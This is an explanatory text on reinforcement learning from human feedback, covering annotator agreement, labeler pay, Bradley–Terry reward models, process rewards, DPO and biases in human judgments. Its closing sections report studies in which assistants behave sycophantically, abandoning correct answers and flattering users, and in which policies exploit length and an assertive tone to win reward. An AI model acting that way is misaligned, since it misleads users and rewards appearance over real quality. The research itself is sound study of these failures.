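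Ordinary users supply feedback at almost no cost. They click a thumb up or down, choose between two chatbot responses shown side by side, or pick one of four generated images. Users know what they wanted, while a contractor has to guess, but they have no instructions and little reason to take care. Kreutzer and Riezler had earlier tried training on about 148,000 star ratings that users of an online shop had given to translated product titles, and it failed. Simulated ratings worked on the same kind of data, so the researchers blamed the unreliability of the users' ratings. They had more success with signals from how people used the shop's search.

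### What disagreement implies

When two of the labelers OpenAI had screened for InstructGPT compared the same pair of responses, they chose the same one 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second group, hired without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently wasn't necessary for agreement, although OpenAI had designed it mainly to find people who notice harmful text.

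Other projects found similar or lower rates. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with Scale AI's labelers on only 38% of sentiment choices and 46% of summaries, but each choice was among four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied samples from the same policy, and about 80% of the easiest.

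Suppose two independent annotators agree on 73% of pairs. A perfect reward model could predict one annotator's label more than 73% of the time, because it would predict the label most annotators would choose, and a second annotator's label is only a noisy guess at that.

For a given pair, let $m$ be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular response, so that $m$ lies between ½ and 1. The best prediction is always the popular response, and it is right with probability $m$. Two annotators agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other, which has probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$. The algebra is simpler with the margin $d=2m-1$, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity:

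$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1+d^2}{2},\qquad \text{best accuracy}=\frac{1+d}{2}$$

Now average over all pairs. Agreement of 73% means that $\mathbb{E}[d^2]=0.46$. Since $d$ is never above 1, $d^2\le d$, and so $\mathbb{E}[d]\ge 0.46$. Since a variance can't be negative, $\mathbb{E}[d]^2\le\mathbb{E}[d^2]$, and so $\mathbb{E}[d]\le\sqrt{0.46}\approx 0.678$. Therefore

$$0.73\;\le\;\text{best average accuracy}\;\le\;0.839$$

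The accuracy is 73% if annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. It is about 84% if all pairs are equally hard and 84% of annotators choose the same answer for each one.

Whether extra labels are worth paying for depends on which of these two cases holds. Second and third opinions don't help when annotators are evenly split, but on a pair where 84% prefer one response, the majority of three annotators picks that response 93% of the time. In OpenAI's summarization data, on pairs that several people had labeled, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreement had come from evenly split pairs, agreement would have stayed at 72%. If every pair had been equally hard, and the researchers judged like the labelers, it would have risen to about 78%. This suggests the data was closer to the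 equally hard case, and a rough calculation puts the ceiling on agreement probably in the low 80s.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, about as well as one labeler predicts another. If the highest possible accuracy on this data was also in the low 80s, the models had still not learned a good part of what the labelers' preferences had in common.

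The calculation assumes that annotators judge independently and that the model doesn't know who is judging. If people disagree because of stable differences in taste, a model that knew which annotator it was predicting could beat 84%. But taste doesn't explain all the disagreement, since agreement rose to about 95% when OpenAI's researchers discussed the summaries with each other. Some of that rise may be politeness, but many of the original disagreements were presumably oversights or different readings of the instructions. High agreement doesn't prove that the judgments are good, because annotators can make the same mistake.

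Discarding doubtful labels leaves less data to train on, and it has mostly failed to improve results. OpenAI's researchers found that excluding the summarization workers with poorer agreement didn't help, and that dropping labels the workers were unsure about generally didn't either. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight most self-consistent of their sixteen raters, agreement between raters rose from 0.28 to 0.51, but the translation system they trained on the filtered ratings was no better.

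### Specialists, rubrics and pay

By 2026, a developer can easily find responses that a careful generalist can't judge, such as a diagnosis or a tax opinion. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit doctors, lawyers and scientists for this work and sell the data to AI developers. According to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article in the Swedish news outlet Dagens PS, the specialists write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct the model's answers.

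Many of them also write *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a good response has to meet. For a letter disputing a hospital bill, a rubric might require that the letter name the charge, ask for an itemized statement and make no legal threats. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) traces the demand for rubrics to programming, where models improved quickly because a computer can check whether code works. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what counts as good work in fields that have no such test.

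The feature follows a content writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project after AI had automated much of her field. Several hundred people were inventing questions that a user might ask, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. A preference label applies only to the two responses compared, but a grader (often a judge model) can apply such a rubric to every response the policy writes to that prompt. However, the rubric's author has to foresee problems that a labeler would only have to notice in a response.

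Human preference labels are still in use. Lambert describes one of the smaller contracts for them, worth about $500,000. The vendor delivers batches weekly for six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. He reports that leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how they balance it against model-generated preferences.

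Pay varies widely. According to Dagens PS, Mercor puts its average at $111 an hour and advertises $110 to $250 for doctors. Mercor's compilation of salary data gives an average of $31 for AI trainers generally and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. Workers on LinkedIn have reported as little as €3. Most of these figures come from Mercor, a recruiter, and they don't show how many paid hours people get. Katya answered an advertisement offering at least $45 an hour. She had to install monitoring software, nobody told her whose model she was training, and the project stopped two days after she started. Her next offer, to assess chatbot conversations, left 45 minutes between signing the contract and the first briefing, on a Sunday evening.

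A communications specialist in bianet's *Humans in the machine* had a similar experience when the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and she lost the pay for any task that ran over. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure, unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' complaints. By contrast, 17 of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that their pay was fair.

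These conditions probably affect the labels too. An annotator can tell within seconds that a paragraph reads well but needs minutes to check a citation. Annotators who lose the fee if they run over time have a good reason to skip the check.

### Letting people supply the reward directly

A person's score could go straight into the policy's update, since a policy gradient can use any number as the reward. Researchers tried something close to this with games and robots well before language models. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people watch a program play Tetris and reward or punish its moves. The program used this feedback indirectly, by learning a model of the trainer's reward and picking the move with the highest predicted reward. By its third game, it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times as fast as the best methods without a trainer. According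 to the instructions in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a session took about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training.

COACH, an algorithm that MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced, removes that model. If the trainer gives feedback $f$ to action $a$ in state $s$, the parameters change by

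$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. This is the ordinary policy gradient with the person's number in place of the advantage.

The substitution is reasonable because people seem to give advantages anyway. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing a forbidden area. The dog followed a fixed script. In the last round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and only the earlier rounds differed. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had watched the dog behave badly before gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8, while people who had already seen it take the roundabout route gave −18.3. In effect, the trainers subtracted a baseline set by what they had come to expect. That baseline changes as the policy improves, so old scores go out of date.

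With COACH, one of the researchers taught a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The robot had only five actions to choose from, and its trainer could see at a glance whether it was doing the right thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft.

For text, researchers had often used artificial scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), for instance, added noise and skew to automatic scores to imitate human raters. Kreutzer and colleagues used real human ratings of their 800 translations. They wanted to adapt a general translation system to TED talks and measured success in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

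The system started at 27.0, and training directly on the human ratings brought it to 27.5. Training on clean automatic scores for the same 800 translations also gave 27.5, so the main problem was having too few ratings rather than noise in them. A reward model trained on the human ratings could score any number of new translations, and training against it brought the system to 28.1. With unlimited automatic scores, computed from reference translations, the system reached 32.5.

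Having people score every response during training would be expensive. OpenAI trained each InstructGPT policy for 256,000 episodes, with one response per episode. If reading and scoring a response takes two minutes, scoring them all would take about 8,500 hours. Forty contractors working full-time could do it in a little over five weeks. It would cost about $265,000 at $31 an hour, or about $950,000 at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour.

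One such run is conceivable, but developers need many. OpenAI trained policies of three sizes, which would require 25,600 hours of scoring, and every change to a setting such as $\lambda$ means another run with new responses to score. At the same pace, scoring the two million episodes that Ziegler and colleagues used to teach a writing style would take about 67,000 hours, although their texts were short and a person could read them faster. Each InstructGPT update used 512 responses, so the computers would also sit idle for about 26 minutes per update, even with all forty contractors scoring at once.

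A rubric written for one prompt saves labor only if the developer reuses the prompt over many runs or samples many responses to it. If the rubric takes three hours to write, that is as long as giving 90 two-minute scores, and InstructGPT's training used each prompt only about eight times per run. Instead of rubrics, OpenAI used a single reward model to score every episode for policies of all three sizes.

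## Reward models: turning comparisons into scores

Developers nearly always build a reward model from a language model, because scoring a text well usually requires understanding it.

### From a language model to one number

As a language model reads, it computes a *hidden state* at each token, a list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. When the model writes, its last layer turns the newest hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a *linear head*, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

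$$r_\phi(x,y)=w\cdot h_T+b$$

Here $h_T$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, $w$ and $b$ are the head's weights and offset, and $\phi$ is the set of all the reward model's parameters. The head uses the last token because each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so only the last one covers the whole response. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the head adds 4,097 parameters. Training adjusts both these and the model's other eight billion parameters.

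OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model this way, starting from a supervised model with 6 billion parameters. It did not use its 175-billion-parameter model, partly because training a reward model of that size could be unstable.

A new head gives meaningless scores, and annotators' choices contain no scores to train it on. Training therefore needs a formula that connects a pair of scores to a choice.

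### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. They gave each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumed that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

An item with three times the strength of another wins three quarters of the time. A linear head can produce negative numbers, so Lambert writes each strength as $p=e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

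$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The *sigmoid* function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for a difference of zero and approaches 1 as the difference grows.

Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. This means maximising the product of the probabilities of all the labels or, equivalently, minimising the average of their negative logarithms. For a single pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

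$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$. The loss is 0.313 if the annotator chose A and 1.313 if they chose B.

The derivative of the loss is $-(1-P)$ with respect to the chosen response's score and $+(1-P)$ with respect to the rejected response's score, where $P$ is the probability that the model assigned to the recorded choice. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount.

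| | Annotator chose A | Annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to that choice | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Loss | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| Push on A's score | +0.269 | −0.731 |
| Push on B's score | −0.269 | +0.731 |
| Scores after a step of size 1 | A 1.469, B −0.069 | A 0.469, B 0.931 |

The last row is a simplification, because training can't change the scores directly. Training changes the parameters, which also changes the scores of every other response.

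A surprising label pushes the scores harder than an expected one. If 73.1% of annotators would choose A, the scores settle at a difference of 1, where the average upward push on A, $0.731\times0.269$, equals the average downward push, $0.269\times0.731$. If annotators were unanimous, the pushes would shrink as the gap widened but never reach zero, so the gap could grow indefinitely. Lambert notes that developers usually train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

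The gap between two scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one response over the other, which may have little to do with how much better the chosen response is. If 95% of annotators prefer a letter without a typo, the fitted gap is 2.94. If most annotators miss a wrong drug dose and only 55% prefer the safe answer, the gap is 0.20. In reinforcement learning, fixing the typo would then raise the reward about 15 times as much as fixing the dose.

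### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 fit a label as well as 1.2 and 0.2, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean score.

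The constant does matter to anyone who compares scores across prompts. A developer who discards every response that scores below zero may throw out good answers to one prompt and keep bad answers to another. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that answers written by its labelers scored zero on average. That shift sets one overall level but doesn't make scores comparable from prompt to prompt.

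In principle, the comparisons fix the spacing of the scores. Doubling every score would change the prediction of 0.731 to 0.881, which would no longer match the labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, and proposes training an ordinary binary classifier instead. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several samples, but policy gradient updates are multiplied by the scores, so two reward models with the same ranking and different spacing train different policies.

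A more serious problem is scoring responses unlike any in the data. Bradley and Terry's formula works well for players in a league, who each play many games, but a response in a preference dataset may appear in only one pair, and new responses from the policy appear in none. The network has to infer their scores from features that winning responses shared. Suppose the responses that cited sources usually won, and their citations were all real. The model may then give a high score to an invented citation, because the training data had no examples of one losing. It returns a number for any text, without indicating whether that number is based on thousands of similar comparisons or on extrapolation. Rafailov and colleagues give this problem as a reason for the KL penalty.

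### Where the assumptions fail

The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that every response has a position on one scale shared by all annotators. If A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C 73.1% of the time, each gap on the scale is 1, so A is 2 above C and must beat it 88.1% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions, that preferences depend only on reward differences and that they are transitive. It reports that real preferences violate both.

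A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle like this effectively. Its best fit here gives all three responses the same score, so the policy gets no signal for choosing among them.

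Even without a cycle, a shared scale can hide disagreement between people. If 60% of people prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer brief ones, the reward model learns to score detailed answers 0.405 higher. If a detailed and a brief response start out equally probable and $\lambda=0.05$, the policy that maximises the objective writes the detailed one about 3,300 times as often. A real training run would probably stop well short of that, but no part of the reward favours giving brief answers to the 40% who prefer them.

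The model also assumes that the random error in each choice is independent. Errors that annotators share break this assumption, and collecting more labels won't remove them. Pairs from one ranking aren't independent either. When OpenAI shuffled such pairs into one large dataset, its reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. OpenAI then processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses, which Lambert describes as a way to keep prompts with more responses from dominating. Processing the pairs together also saved computation, since nine responses need only nine scores to cover all 36 pairs.

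The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the idea of a single score to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if a person's preferences obey four axioms, including transitivity, one utility function can represent those preferences. According to the lecture, essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift while people are labeling, depend on how a question is framed, and have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number.

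Yet the formula has been hard to improve on. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Every version with a modified loss had a lower average score on reward model benchmarks than the version with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. They caution that this result covers only one family of models.

Some modifications try to use information that a plain choice discards. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the sigmoid. The margin grew with the strength of the annotator's preference, so a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other by more. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2 and a margin of 3, the push on each score rises from 0.269 to 0.881. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. The Plackett–Luce model handles a whole ranking by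 treating it as a choice of the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking the responses in that order is $0.665\times0.731=0.486$.

### Scores for steps and unfinished responses

A single score for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 6 in three steps:

1. 10 × 6 = 60
2. 7 × 6 = 48
3. 60 + 48 = 108

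The second step is wrong, since 7 × 6 is 42. An *outcome reward model* learns from a label for the final answer and predicts, at every token, whether that answer will be correct. Here, the training label is 0 for all three lines, even though the first is correct. A *process reward model* learns from a label for each step. The first step is labeled correct and the second incorrect. The third could also be labeled correct, because the addition is right given the earlier steps. Lambert explains that the labels concern whether a step is correct, not whether the solution is on the right path.

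Neither kind of model needs pairs, but step labels require a person or another model to check every line. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tries to get scores for unfinished responses from ordinary preference pairs. The linear head can produce a score at any token, but the Bradley–Terry loss trains it only at the last one. Nikulkov cut responses in half and checked whether the reward model gave the first half of the preferred response the higher score. A standard model built on Llama 3.1 8B was right 51.1% of the time, about chance, compared with 92.6% on complete responses.

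His method, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two penalties to the loss. Writing $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ for the final score, the additional loss for each response is

$$0.1\sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\bar r_{k+1}\big)^2+0.01\sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\bar r_K\big)^2$$

The bar marks that score as a fixed target during training. The mean of an uncertain quantity is the number with the smallest average squared distance from it. If responses with a given opening score 2 half the time and 0 the other half, the best score for that opening is 1. Both penalties therefore push each partial score toward the expected final score, which is also what PPO's value model is trained to predict.

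With these penalties, the Llama model's accuracy on half-finished responses rose to 84.7%, while its accuracy on complete ones barely changed, at 92.5%. The gain depended heavily on the base model. For Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9% at 32 billion parameters but only from 52.3% to 57.6% at 1.7 billion. In one example, a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct.

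Labels for each step still carry more information. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in mathematical solutions, the new method scored 44.9, against 78.3 for a model trained on step labels. That model was also nine times as large, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

In PPO, one frozen network could serve as both reward model and value model, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A related setup trained a small add-on to the frozen network. A judge model preferred the resulting policy's responses 33.7% of the time and the ordinary policy's 34.3%. The remaining comparisons were ties or depended on the order in which the responses were shown.

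The partial scores only spread one judgment of quality over the response, because their changes from token to token sum to the final score. If the final score is wrong, the partial scores are trained to predict the wrong number. They also depend on which model writes the rest of the response. A strong model might recover from a poor opening when a weak one would not, so the same opening would have a different expected final score for each model.

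### Labels from users' reactions

Chatbot users often react to a response in their next message, for example by thanking the model or pointing out a mistake. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such reactions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They first had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

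To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement. They used a language model to sort reactions into five categories: rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement, explicit satisfaction and unclear. They discarded most of the unclear cases, which left 186,000 responses with grades from 1 to 4.

These grades are *ordinal*, meaning that 4 is better than 3 but not necessarily by the same amount as 3 is better than 2. The reward model predicts the probability that a grade $g$ exceeds each of the three lower levels, and its score is

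$$R=1+P(g>1)+P(g>2)+P(g>3)$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7, the expected grade. Each grade applies to one response, so the scores have no free constant for each prompt, and 2.7 should mean the same thing for every prompt. On 948 held-out responses to different prompts, the WildReward models separated satisfied from dissatisfied users significantly better than models trained on pairs. However, the test labels came from the same collection as the training data and much the same labeling procedure, which favours WildReward.

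Users' reactions can be unfair, especially when a model rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the smaller WildReward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts that call for a refusal, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer should win. So the corrections also made the model score refusals too highly on harmless prompts. Such a small share of labels can greatly change a reward model's accuracy, and most developers would have no particular reason to look for them.

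### Cleaning up forty million comparisons

Liu and colleagues instead tried to improve reward models by changing the data, while keeping the standard architecture and the plain Bradley–Terry loss. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, many of them labeled by language models, and kept 26 million.

The procedure starts with a small set of pairs that people check carefully. Annotators must check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Language models then label more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and test it on the human-checked set. They look for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong, label those, and repeat. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs.

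They used no further human labor on the remaining tens of millions of pairs. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, they kept the label. Otherwise, language models decided. They also trained a second reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it as another filter.

In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated ones didn't improve on the initial reward model at all. By contrast, training on 290,000 curated pairs was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters, in average benchmark accuracy. (How well such accuracy predicts the quality of a trained policy is a separate matter.)

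Human checking helped mainly when people had tools. The average benchmark score started at 71.0. It rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines, other language models and notes on what to look for. Filtering by language models without human examples raised it by only 0.1 points.

Liu and colleagues were finding labels that were wrong, whereas OpenAI was dropping labels on which people disagreed or felt unsure. This difference may explain why OpenAI found that discarding doubtful labels rarely helps. When Liu and colleagues reversed the preferences in rejected pairs and added them back, the average rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels were evidently backwards.

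### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs and the same Bradley–Terry loss but trains the policy itself. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, in which the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

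$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. It's exactly the kind of constant that comparisons leave open, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

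The policy's log-probabilities now replace a reward model's scores. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both terms are zero, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. With $\lambda=0.1$, a score difference of 1 requires the odds between the chosen and rejected responses to shift by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. For two 100-token responses, a 5% rise in the probability of each token in the chosen response and a 5% fall for each token in the rejected one is enough.

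Xiao and Zhu compare DPO to supervised learning. It requires no separate reward model, value model or sampling during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering in single-turn dialogue.

Like a reward model's loss, the DPO loss depends only on a difference between the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response becomes half as probable and the rejected one a hundredth as probable, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.517, although the policy is now less likely to write the preferred response. The lost probability has to go to other responses, possibly ones no annotator has seen. In ordinary RLHF, the policy would soon write some of those responses and a reward model would score them, but in DPO with a fixed dataset nothing scores them.

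Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how the frequency of generating responses from the updated model affects DPO training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs built from the model's own responses. An answer checker labeled the mathematics responses, and a reward model scored responses to ordinary user requests. The researchers varied only the frequency and kept the same sources of scores throughout.

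| Training | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval 2, % wins (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, responses from the starting model only | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new model every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new model at every update | 58.7 | 83.1 |

On mathematics, updating the generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. The samples can therefore be somewhat out of date, but they can't all come from the starting model. Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern with WildReward. Training on fixed pairs raised a policy's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 58.6, and using new pairs generated during training raised it to 62.6, though the second run also sampled eight responses per prompt instead of four.

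A likely reason is that once the policy has almost stopped making the mistakes in the rejected responses, it can learn little more from those pairs, which don't cover the mistakes it has started to make. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) adds that sampling from the current policy improves what it writes, while training on fixed data improves its ability to classify the responses in that data, which evidently doesn't guarantee that it can produce good ones.

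DPO may also be less accurate at judging responses. When Nikulkov trained scorers on the same preference data, a DPO-style scorer built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better complete response 84.4% of the time, compared with 92.6% for an ordinary reward model. He used different training software and settings for the two, which may explain part of the gap.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on fresh samples can make DPO unstable. Fresh samples also need labels. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled several responses to each user request, scored them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a pair. Online DPO therefore brings back the separate scorer that the original method removed.

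## What human judgments reward besides quality

A reward model trained on people's choices also learns their mistakes, and the effect on the policy depends on whether those mistakes are random, such as an occasional misclick, or systematic, such as a tendency to assume longer answers are better. Collecting more labels doesn't remove systematic errors.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, but every annotator clicks the wrong button 20% of the time. The recorded share for A falls to $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead in score shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. A is still ahead, but collecting more labels only makes the estimate of this smaller lead more precise.

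Training can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the policy. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one agrees with the user, and 52% of annotators choose it for that reason. Nobody would notice this bias in ten labels, but a reward model trained on a million would learn it almost exactly and score the agreeable response $\log(0.52/0.48)=0.08$ higher. If the two responses start out equally probable and $\lambda=0.05$, the policy that maximises the objective multiplies the odds of the agreeable one by $e^{0.08/0.05}\approx5$ and writes it 83% of the time.

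### Length

The longer of two responses is often more informative, so preferring length isn't always a mistake. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three public datasets: WebGPT, which contains human judgments of long answers to questions; Stack, which uses upvotes on technical forums as labels; and RLCD, for which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies.

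To separate the effect of length from other changes, one study sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Any part of the overall gain not explained by increases within bins came from longer responses replacing shorter ones.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
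| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per response, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT labels favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that in the high-confidence pairs the preferred response tended to be the longer one. When the models were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer response higher.

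They then replaced the reward model with a formula, $1-|\text{length}/L-1|$, which is highest at a target length $L$ and ignores content. Language models prompted to act as annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models.

The simulated annotators may favour length, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the kept responses were longer than the length-trained policy's but won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect the difference came from the KL penalty, which discourages padding and repetition. Adding detail may have let the policy write more with a smaller penalty.

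Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often gave mixed results. On Stack, responses became shorter, and the simulated annotators preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little besides length. These models were small by current standards, and a larger reward model might learn more from the same labels.

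### Assertiveness

An assertive tone can hide factual errors from annotators. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate responses from 1 to 5 and another to mark specific errors in the same responses. Refusals lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered it much less.

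They then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their counts with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and they missed more in assertive responses. They also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer.

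Rated assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. That number alone doesn't show bias, since a model may well sound surer when it is right, but the missed errors do. (The researchers concede that their own annotations weren't strictly unbiased.)

The evidence about trained policies is weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with on-policy RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Cohere also used preference scores to train its model, but not on-policy. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

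### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five assistants from three companies. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, gave up correct answers when the user asked "are you sure?", leaned towards answers the user had hinted at, and repeated users' mistakes. The researchers also examined preference data and found that people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a truthful one.

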